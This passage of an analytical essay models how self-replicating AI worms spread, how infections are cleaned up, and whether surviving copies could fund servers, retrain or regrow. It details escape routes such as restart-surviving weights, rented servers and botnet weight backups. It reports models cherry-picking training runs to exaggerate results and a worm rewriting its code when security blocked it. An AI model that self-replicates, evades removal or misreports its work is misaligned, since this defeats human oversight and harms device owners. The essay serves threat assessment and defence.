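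The 81% is Opus 4.6's success rate at installing a different model, Qwen3.5-122B, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on its own servers. Qwen3.5-122B is weaker and succeeded in only 19% of its own attempts. The 33% for Qwen3.6-27B is better evidence about persistence, because that model was copying itself. That figure comes from 48 attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 47%. The model also ran on a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. At 4 bits per parameter it would fit on a gaming card, but nobody has shown that it would do as well there.

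Copies of the 122-billion-parameter model could also make further copies. When they attacked new targets with different flaws, 9% of attempts succeeded at the second step and 6% at the third. In a separate demonstration, the 27-billion-parameter model spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, leaving a working copy on each. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. If each copy had only one attempt with a 33% chance of success, a chain would get through three steps about 4% of the time.

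The targets were easy to break into. Each had one simple flaw, and none had intrusion detection, a website firewall or a limit on repeated login attempts. The website also held the login details for the whole machine, which real websites rarely do. The researchers told the agent where to find its target, and every target had the graphics chips the model needed.

### A worm loose on a simulated company network

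In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm that had to find its own targets. They built a network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers and small internet-connected devices, and released the worm from a single machine. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that runs on one data-centre graphics card. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening.

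On average, the worm took control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20 of them. In some runs, the line of copies reached seven generations. The number of infected machines grew from one to about 21 in a week, doubling every 1.6 days on average. The worm probably spread faster at first and slowed as it ran out of easy targets.

Single-card models tend to repeat attacks that have already failed, and they lose track of what they have learned. To compensate, Guan and colleagues wrapped the model in an elaborate program that divided the work into stages, recorded discoveries and supplied relevant security knowledge when needed. This suggests that testing a small model on its own may underestimate what it can do as part of a well-made worm.

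In this experiment, only some of the infected machines held the model's weights. On machines without a suitable graphics card, the worm installed only its agent program, which sent requests to a model running on another machine. If that machine went down, the agent could switch to a different one, but it couldn't do anything if defenders disconnected every machine running the model.

The conditions again favoured the worm. The researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine, whereas a real network also contains many machines with no known way in. None of the test machines ran software that actively blocks intruders, and nobody tried to remove the worm. But the researchers also deliberately left out features that would have hidden the worm, and a criminal would presumably add them.

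In all these experiments, researchers told the models to spread. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests up to late 2025.

### How quickly infections disappear

None of these experiments included a clean-up. One of the best studies of what happens to infected household devices, *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), tracked Mirai infections among customers of a European internet provider. Mirai is malware that appeared in 2016 and took over cameras, routers and video recorders, mostly by trying default passwords. The researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to three groups. The provider quarantined the first group, blocking nearly all of their internet access and showing them a page about the infection. The second group got only an email, and the third heard nothing for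 two weeks. The researchers also tracked business customers, whom the provider never notified.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Because the groups were small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 80% to 97% for quarantined customers, and from about 60% to 85% for customers who heard nothing. But the difference between those two groups is unlikely to be due to chance. Email made no measurable difference.

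Quarantine worked even though many customers misunderstood the problem. About a third ran a virus scanner on their PC, which does nothing for an infected camera, but some 40% unplugged or disconnected a device, which works.

Three-quarters of the infections disappeared without any notice to the customer, partly because Mirai runs only in working memory and vanishes when the device restarts. When Çetin and colleagues restarted seven vulnerable devices in their laboratory and put them back online, six were reinfected within 48 minutes. Yet only 5 of the 97 customers they followed for a further five months had another infection, and they found no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

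Mirai declined slowly even though individual devices were cleaned up quickly. The number of infected customers observed each day on the provider's network fell from about 150 to under 80 in a little over five months. If infections disappeared at the same rate as in the group that was not notified, a decline this slow means that new infections replaced around 95% of those that disappeared.

### When a population of copies shrinks

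The reproduction number makes it possible to combine clean-up rates like these with a worm's speed:

reproduction number = new copies per copy per day × average number of days a copy lasts

If every copy has the same chance of removal each day, this is equivalent to

reproduction number = halving time ÷ doubling time

The doubling time is how long the population would take to double without any removals, and the halving time is how long removal would take to halve it if no copy made new ones. When the doubling time is longer than the halving time, the number is below one and the worm dies out.

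With quarantine, 8% of the Mirai infections were left after 14 days, so the number of infections halved about every 3.8 days on average. With no notice, 26% were left, so it halved about every 7.2 days.

| Doubling time with no removal | Reproduction number with quarantine | Reproduction number with no notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| 2 days | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 4 days | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| 5 days | 0.77 | 1.4 |
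| 8 days | 0.48 | 0.90 |

Quarantine makes the biggest difference to worms that spread at a moderate speed. If nobody acts, a worm that would double every five days without removals still doubles about every 16 days with them. If providers quarantine every infected customer, the number of copies halves about every 17 days. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days for household devices, which is in the range where the response determines whether the worm grows or shrinks, although a worm at the fast end would grow either way.

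The removal rate in the study was not constant. Half of the quarantined infections were gone in about a day, and the rest lasted much longer. But the reproduction number depends on how long infections last on average. If the remaining infections kept disappearing at the slow pace of the second week, the average would be about 4 or 5 days with quarantine and 11 days without notice. The constant rates give similar averages of 5.5 and 10.4 days, so the table is a fair guide for infections like Mirai.

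A bigger problem is that providers can't quarantine infections they don't know about. This provider relied on a list from the Shadowserver Foundation, a security non-profit. On a given day, the list included only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' own sensors found. If the provider had quarantined only a tenth of infected customers, about 76% of all infected customers would have been clean after two weeks. The halving time would be 6.8 days, hardly better than doing nothing. The real halving time would be somewhat shorter, because a device that stays infected has many chances to appear on the list.

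The table also assumes that copies never run out of devices to infect, but as a worm spreads, more of its attempts reach devices that already have it. With a reproduction number of 1.9, the worm would level off once it was on a little under half of the vulnerable devices. For the same reason, defenders can stop it with no clean-up beyond quarantine if they protect about half of those devices in advance. With a reproduction number of 3.6, they would have to protect 72%.

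On data-centre hardware, removal would probably matter less than the supply of targets. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes in the Palisade experiment, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. A copy that made one attempt an hour for ten days and succeeded a third of the time would leave 80 new copies, and those would leave 6,400, which is faster than people could remove them. But the worm would need thousands of badly protected servers with suitable graphics chips, and Air and colleagues think finding them is likely to be the main bottleneck.

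### Why an AI worm might do better than Mirai

One patch reduces an AI worm's reproduction number less than an ordinary worm's, because the AI worm can look for another way in. In an experiment by Guan and colleagues, the worm exploited three flaws that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended, by reading the published warnings about them. So a worm's knowledge does not have to go out of date as quickly as its model's weights, as long as the worm can still reach new information.

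The worm also sometimes rewrote its own code when a security control blocked it, though nobody had told it to improve itself. Mirai didn't adapt in this way.

Copies that start again after a device restarts would also be harder to remove. Much of the natural clean-up in the Mirai study happened because people switched their devices off and on. There is a strong reason for a worm that carries gigabytes of weights to store them on the device's disk, where they survive a restart, and some ordinary malware already starts itself again afterwards. Çetin and colleagues warn that their high clean-up rates will change if attackers make malware that survives restarts.

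The business customers may therefore be a better guide than the households. Çetin and colleagues suspect that business devices stay on for longer, and only 58% were clean after two weeks. At that rate, the number of infections halves about every 11 days. A worm that doubles every eight days without removal would die out at the household removal rate but grow at the business rate.

### Why it might do worse

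Mirai's program is well under a megabyte. The weights of a 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits take up about 4.5 GB, thousands of times more, and the worm has to transfer them for every new copy. Downloading that much to a TV box is not suspicious, since an evening of high-definition video uses about as much data. Uploading that much is unusual, though, and an internet provider can see the volume even if the data is encrypted.

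The new copy could download the weights from a public site instead. In some of the successful Palisade runs, the agent did this without the researchers suggesting it. But the site's operators could notice the pattern of downloads or take the file down, leaving the worm to spread from its own copies.

Running the model is also hard to hide. Air and colleagues list unusual use of graphics chips, new programs serving a model, and network scanning among the signs defenders could look for. They point out that companies working with AI produce much of the same activity every day, and that their agents moved and installed the files differently each time. Homes lack that background activity, since very few people have a television box that is supposed to run a language model. A box that ran one constantly would probably get hot and respond slowly, and its owner might unplug it without ever suspecting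 an AI.

A model split across several devices would be much more fragile. Anthropic's researchers needed 15 TV boxes to run a 26-billion-parameter model. If boxes dropped out as often as Mirai infections disappeared when owners weren't notified, the group would lose one about every 17 hours. At the rate seen with quarantine, it would lose one every 9 hours. Even the lowest estimate for setting up a smaller model at TV-box speed was 28 hours, so the group would lose boxes faster than it could recover unless it had plenty of spares or could reuse an earlier set-up. This is a strong reason for a worm on household devices to use a model that fits on one device, but in 2026 such models were the least able to copy themselves.

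### What ordinary security would stop

An AI worm needs weaknesses to exploit, and so far AI-driven attacks have exploited familiar ones. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also said that the agents were noisy and therefore easy to detect, but that this might change if future tools did more to hide their activity.

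The NCSC was talking about attacks that people direct against organisations, not about AI that spreads by itself. The lesson still applies to company networks, because a worm would have to get in through the same weaknesses. If good security practice protects most of the machines a worm could infect, the worm may not be able to sustain itself there. The statement is much less reassuring about the devices in Anthropic's scenario, such as off-brand TV boxes, which have no security team and often no updates to install.

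Better attackers could weaken it even for offices. A week later, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had just solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, in which nobody had planted a flaw, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported on December 1. That result undercuts the objection that AI agents succeed only against targets designed to be easy. The two were probably frontier models, which scattered hardware couldn't run, but they could still find flaws that a smaller model might later use.

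The same ability helps defenders. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, says AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in one month. However, fixes reduce a worm's reproduction number only once they are installed on the devices. The agency's technology chief for architecture also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

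### Removing the last copy

A population with a reproduction number below one shrinks, but it can take a long time to reach zero. If the worm with a doubling time of five days had 10,000 copies when providers started to quarantine every infected customer, the expected number would take more than seven months to fall below one. If the providers stopped after three months, a few hundred copies would be left, and their number would start to grow again.

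The last copies would probably also be the hardest to remove. In the Mirai study, 88% of the quarantined customers were clean after five days, but only another 4% became clean in the following nine. At that pace, the remaining infections would halve about every 15 days. The infections left among customers who received no notice disappeared at nearly the same pace. These later figures come from only a handful of customers, but some people plausibly ignore even a quarantine or can't work out which device caused it.

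Clean-up also differs from place to place. Çetin and colleagues found infected addresses in 232 countries and territories, and they doubt that quarantine will become common because providers have little incentive to pay for it. If providers use quarantine in networks with 90% of the vulnerable devices and do nothing in the rest, the outcome depends on how the five-day worm picks its targets. If it picks them at random from the whole internet, most new copies land where removal is fast, so its overall reproduction number is about 0.84 and it dies out. If copies mainly infect devices near them, the number stays at 1.4 in the unprotected networks, where the worm can keep growing and sending copies everywhere else.

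A worm can die out by chance when very few copies are left. One copy is enough to restore a model, but it may not restart an outbreak, since someone may unplug its device before it has spread. With a reproduction number of 1.9 and a constant removal rate, a single copy's line dies out about half the time. For ten copies in separate places, the chance that all ten lines die out is roughly 1 in 700.

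These calculations cover running copies, and quarantine doesn't affect weights stored unused on a disk. If the model is open-weight, as it was in the worms researchers have tested, a clean-up can remove the worm but not the model.

It would also be hard to know when every copy had been removed. Defenders find infected devices by the traffic they send, so an infected device that sends none looks the same as a clean one. Çetin and colleagues therefore kept watching for three weeks after the 14-day period ended, and 34 customers, or 15% of those they followed, showed signs of infection again.

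## Whether surviving copies could grow back into a serious threat

A few copies that outlast a clean-up are still stuck on poor machines. To become a serious threat, they would have to go through five steps:

1. Keep the weights intact.
2. Get money, or access to other people's computers.
3. Move onto better hardware.
4. Multiply there faster than people remove them.
5. Become more capable.

Keeping the weights intact is easy, because a program can check a file for damage and repair it from another copy. In experiments, AIs have moved to other machines and copied themselves, though only on machines that researchers had left open to attack. It is less clear that copies could earn money, and least clear that they could become more capable.

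Surviving copies can keep trying for years, which makes them more likely to eventually get into a good server. If one in a thousand break-in attempts succeeds, a copy that makes ten attempts a day has a 97% chance of getting into one within a year. Repetition helps much less when a model lacks an ability altogether, so persistence does little to improve the model itself.

### Money and better hardware

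A worm pays nothing to run on household devices, so it could spend everything it earned on better hardware. At $2 an hour per chip, renting a server with eight H100 chips costs about $11,500 a month. The Kimwolf botnet had room for about 133,000 copies of the model that Anthropic's researchers ran on TV boxes. Together, those copies could pay for one such server if each earned just under nine cents a month.

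Spending the money may be harder than earning it, because large cloud companies usually ask for a payment card and sometimes proof of identity. In the first RepliBench results, from 2025, frontier models could start servers at cloud providers but struggled with identity checks. Models have improved a great deal since then. Some smaller companies rent ordinary servers to anyone who pays in Bitcoin, and accept orders placed by software.

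Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, designed a program for such a company. The program, EternalSeedBox, pays for its own servers and launches copies of itself. Each copy runs on a rented server, shares freely licensed videos and holds a Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours, it goes through a fixed set of rules:

- If it has less than two days of rent left, it sends its money to the richest other copy and lets its server expire.
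- If it has less than 30 days left, it buys more time.
- If it can pay for a new server and still keep a reserve, normally 90 days' rent, it rents one, installs a copy there and hands over 40% of its remaining Bitcoin.
- Otherwise it waits.

Dogariu and Pouwelse ran this program on a simulated Bitcoin network and a simulated server market, where a server cost €98 a month. With €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 days, and the last one expired on day 153. €10,000 pays for about 3,060 days of server time however many servers share it, so reproduction only divided the same money among more servers.

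In a second run, the fleet received a simulated income and stayed at roughly 40 to 80 servers until the run ended on day 510, with 268 births and 190 deaths. But the payments were ten times the rent, partly because the simulation's payment network lost about half of them. No customer paid for anything, and Dogariu and Pouwelse leave open who would.

For copies that rent their hardware, growth depends on how far income exceeds rent. If a new copy costs one month's rent up front, then

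days to pay for one new copy = 30 ÷ (income ÷ rent − 1)

A copy that earns twice its rent can pay for another copy in 30 days, while one that earns 20% more than its rent needs 150 days. A copy that earns less than its rent eventually shuts down.

EternalSeedBox contains no AI model, so the experiment is not evidence that an AI agent could support itself. The program never has to find customers, get past an identity check or react when a provider bans it. It rents servers without AI chips, all from one company. Each copy also checks a code repository every minute and installs any update, so whoever controls the repository controls all the copies. The experiment does suggest that buying servers and installing copies requires no intelligence. A small program could do that part of regrowth while a large model stayed in storage.

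The experiment also included a simple form of natural selection. Each copy inherited a slightly altered level of caution, which set the size of its reserve. While income was coming in, the less cautious copies reproduced about 50% faster, and the more cautious ones were no better at surviving pauses in income. Caution might have helped if someone had been hunting the copies, but nobody was.

Copies could also break into better hardware instead of renting it. The model in Palisade Research's demonstration reached three more countries in under three hours, so a copy can move quickly once it has a way into a good server. It is less clear how many such servers are open to attack and how soon their owners would notice.

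### How training over the internet works

Surviving copies could run faster and in larger numbers on better servers, but they would still be the same model. Lasting improvement usually requires changing the model's weights, which takes training.

In ordinary training on many machines, each machine holds a copy of the model and works on different text. After every step, the machines average the changes they have calculated. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that, for a model with 671 billion parameters trained over home connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each round of averaging would take about eight days and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

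Low-communication training reduces communication delays between machines in three ways. Machines can exchange model updates less often, and a method called DiLoCo lets each one take up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. They can also send less data each time by sending only the largest changes, rounded to a few bits, and saving the rest for later rounds. They can also keep computing while the data travels.

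These methods waste computing power, because the longer machines work separately, the more their results diverge. According to Epoch AI, going from one machine to eight wastes about a third of the computing power. If the same pattern held for 10,000 machines, they would need about six times as much computing power as a data centre to get the same result.

The largest model known to have finished training this way is Covenant-72B, from March 2026. Up to 20 participants at a time trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Each participant computed for 20 minutes, then exchanged changes to the model for about 70 seconds. Compression cut the data each one sent from 288 GB to about 2 GB. The model scored about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) says people would have been pleased to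 use it in 2023 or 2024.

But the participants were not using home computers. Each had to hold the whole 72-billion-parameter model and the extra numbers that training requires, which together take more than a terabyte of memory. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips.

In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on a network much closer to scattered consumer hardware. They split the model into seven groups of layers, so that each machine had to hold only one group, and the machines compressed the data they sent each other by a factor of about 100. Over 40 days, 330 contributors took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The network was 63% as efficient as a group of H100 chips in one place and produced a model almost as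 good.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Arithmetic operations | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 servers, each with eight H100s |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 5 × 10²³ | Up to 20 servers, each with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B, trained with Agora (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 3 × 10²² | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer cards |

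*Bittensor Is About To Break Its Own AI Record Again*, an article on the cryptocurrency enthusiast site TAO Daily, mentions two larger attempts, a planned model with 100 billion parameters and one with 176 billion that is in the early stages of training.

### How far it could scale

At the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest models trained in data centres. The computing used for internet training had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Epoch AI calculates that internet training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubts that they will.

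The main obstacle is getting enough chips. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to buy a data centre that could train a frontier model of late 2025. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that internet training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

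A hidden AI would have a harder time than either project, because it couldn't openly ask for volunteers and would have to pay for machines or break into them. The Kimwolf botnet, with the computing power of about 40 H100s, would need about four years to train a 30-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens, a typical amount for a recent model of that size. That estimate assumes no losses from slow connections. Holding the model during training would take the combined memory of 120 TV boxes. The same training would take about nine years at the Agora network's pace.

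Adapting an existing model takes far less work. In *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes*, Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2026) had machines pass on only about 5% of the numbers they would normally exchange between layers. A second group of machines occasionally makes full passes without compression, and the system uses the results to correct errors. This made training up to nine times faster over connections of about 200 megabits a second. When machines with the same layers also compressed the changes they exchanged, training became more than 40 times faster without making the model worse. These speedups are relative to uncompressed training over the same slow links, not to training in a data centre. According to their analysis, the correction step would not help when training a model from scratch.

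Reinforcement learning may suit scattered machines best, because most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which each machine can do by itself. The company Prime Intellect improved a 32-billion-parameter model by using more than 800 machines to generate attempts and a smaller group to do the training.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, mention that full decentralisation could lead to "ungovernable, unshutdownable AIs", but call this speculative. The 2026 training runs were not fully decentralised. The company behind Agora decided which machines could join and stored the saved versions of the model. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their model updates through Cloudflare's storage service. Cutting off these services would at least have interrupted the training.

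### Whether a copy could improve itself

An AI with enough machines would still have to work out what training would help. Researchers at Epoch AI tested this kind of ability in October 2026 (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). They gave two frontier models 3,000 hours of chip time each, but no internet access, and asked them to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with those of a method that humans had recently published and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

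GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% before the researchers allowed for how much it slowed training. It also seemed to copy earlier work. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Newer models that already knew the human method did better but still didn't match it, which suggests they had trouble carrying out ideas as well as inventing them.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the luckiest ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The researchers caught this because they checked the work. If an AI did the same while retraining itself with nobody checking, it could replace its weights with a version that was no better, or worse.

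Other tests have given similar results. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

In Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), five models given 12 hours and H100 chips fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning research tasks.

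All these tests used models in data centres, most of them far too large for scattered hardware. Small copies on home computers would probably do worse.

The results may soon be out of date, though. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. But that progress comes from new models, so a model that escaped in 2026 would still have the research ability of a 2026 model in 2030. The danger would be much greater if a future model could already do AI research unaided when it escaped, although it would still need a lot of computing power for its experiments.

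A model can also get better at a task by learning from earlier attempts, without any change to its weights. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three new frontier models were the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. Older models now in storage would presumably be worse at this.

### What happens to stored weights over time

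A stored model becomes cheaper to run as chips improve. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, the old model would cost a quarter as much to run after five years. Its owner, or the model itself, could spend the savings on longer reasoning, more copies, or many attempts at a problem, keeping the best. Better software around the model could also help, as it did for the worm on the simulated company network. All of this would improve the model's results without changing its weights.

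New models would improve much faster. If they cut the cost of the same work by a factor of three each year, which is slower than recent estimates, it would fall about 240-fold in five years. The old model would then cost about 60 times as much to use as a new one, so it would have little chance of earning enough to pay its rent in an open market.

Old hardware also gets cheaper. If today's servers lose value as quickly as the V100 chips of 2017 have, a hobbyist in the mid-2030s might be able to afford one that can run a frontier model from 2026. That would remove one of the main obstacles to restarting a stored model, but the model would be almost ten years old by then.

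A copy that was becoming outdated could download a newer open-weight model and pass on its instructions, notes, money and list of infected machines. The new model would replace the original, but because it was trained differently, it might refuse the instructions or follow them differently. If the old model had goals of its own, it would need to get a more capable successor to share them, which is a version of the problem AI developers face. After the switch, defenders could no longer end the outbreak by deleting every copy of the original weights.

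### What stored weights add to models anyone can download

A hidden copy adds little to what an attacker can already do if an equally good open-weight model is available. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, open-weight models are only six to seven months behind frontier models in cybersecurity. A stolen frontier model would therefore lose most of its hacking advantage within a year.

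Stored weights could matter for longer if the model was trained on dangerous material that developers keep out of public models, or if it has harmful goals that public models lack. The same is true if companies stop releasing open-weight models, because public models would then no longer catch up.

The most serious case is one in which a capable model escapes before a halt in AI development. Developers would not release a comparable public model during the halt, so the escaped copy would keep its lead for as long as the halt lasted. This is different from a small worm on TV boxes growing into a capable model.

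### Conditions for and against regrowth

Surviving copies wouldn't gain an advantage just from the passage of time, but particular events could help them. For example, after several quiet years, internet providers and governments might stop paying for clean-up, and the number of infected machines could start to rise again after a long decline. Such a recovery would matter most in the first few years, before the model fell far behind newer ones.

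A war could stop countries from sharing information about infected machines, and a government might tolerate copies that mainly harmed its enemy. Attacks on data centres would also reduce the defenders' advantage. But governments at war tend to watch networks and control valuable equipment more closely, so war could either help or hinder the copies overall.

Cheap, plentiful chips would help any copy that could pay for them, and would make its server harder to notice among the many others running AI models. The chips would also help defenders, who could buy far more of them.

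Human helpers would probably make the biggest difference. One person can open a bank account, pass an identity check, buy a server and restart a stored model. Someone might do this for money, out of sympathy for the AI or because it had deceived them. A single helper could make up for several abilities the copies lack, though not the ability to improve themselves.

The strongest reason to doubt regrowth is that a surviving copy would become much easier to find as soon as it started to grow. Renting servers leaves payment records, and running and copying a large model are much easier to notice than a file on a forgotten disk. Authorities who knew about the danger could require server companies to check their customers and report suspicious use, without having to search every home.

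Defenders would also have the advantage that the surviving copies wouldn't change. If they had found even one complete copy during the first outbreak, they could run it in isolation, see how it tries to spread and train their own AI to recognise it. They could repeat these tests each year with better models. This advantage would shrink if the copies altered their weights or switched to another model, and it would help little if nobody kept watching for the copies.

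### Helping a stronger AI or a group of people

A weak population of AI copies has to become more capable before it can threaten humanity, unless it works for a stronger AI.

A botnet of consumer devices would give a stronger AI in a data centre almost no extra computing power. The largest data centres at the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, or 7,500 times as much as the Kimwolf botnet. But the AI could use two million home internet connections to hide the source of an attack or flood a target with traffic. It could also store an encrypted backup of its weights on the devices. The developers could still switch off their data centre, but an accomplice could then use the backup to restart the model somewhere else.

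This could happen only if the stronger AI were already working against its developers and able to get its weights out. It would also have to rely on small models that make frequent mistakes, and any mistake could expose it. An ordinary botnet with no AI could provide the same connections and storage, and might be more dependable.

Criminal groups already use ordinary botnets. An AI worm could give them a botnet that breaks into new devices on its own and keeps running after the police arrest its operators, which could make serious crime harder to stop. A group that wanted a model's advice on making a biological weapon would gain much less from the worm, since the group could download an open-weight model and run it on its own computer.
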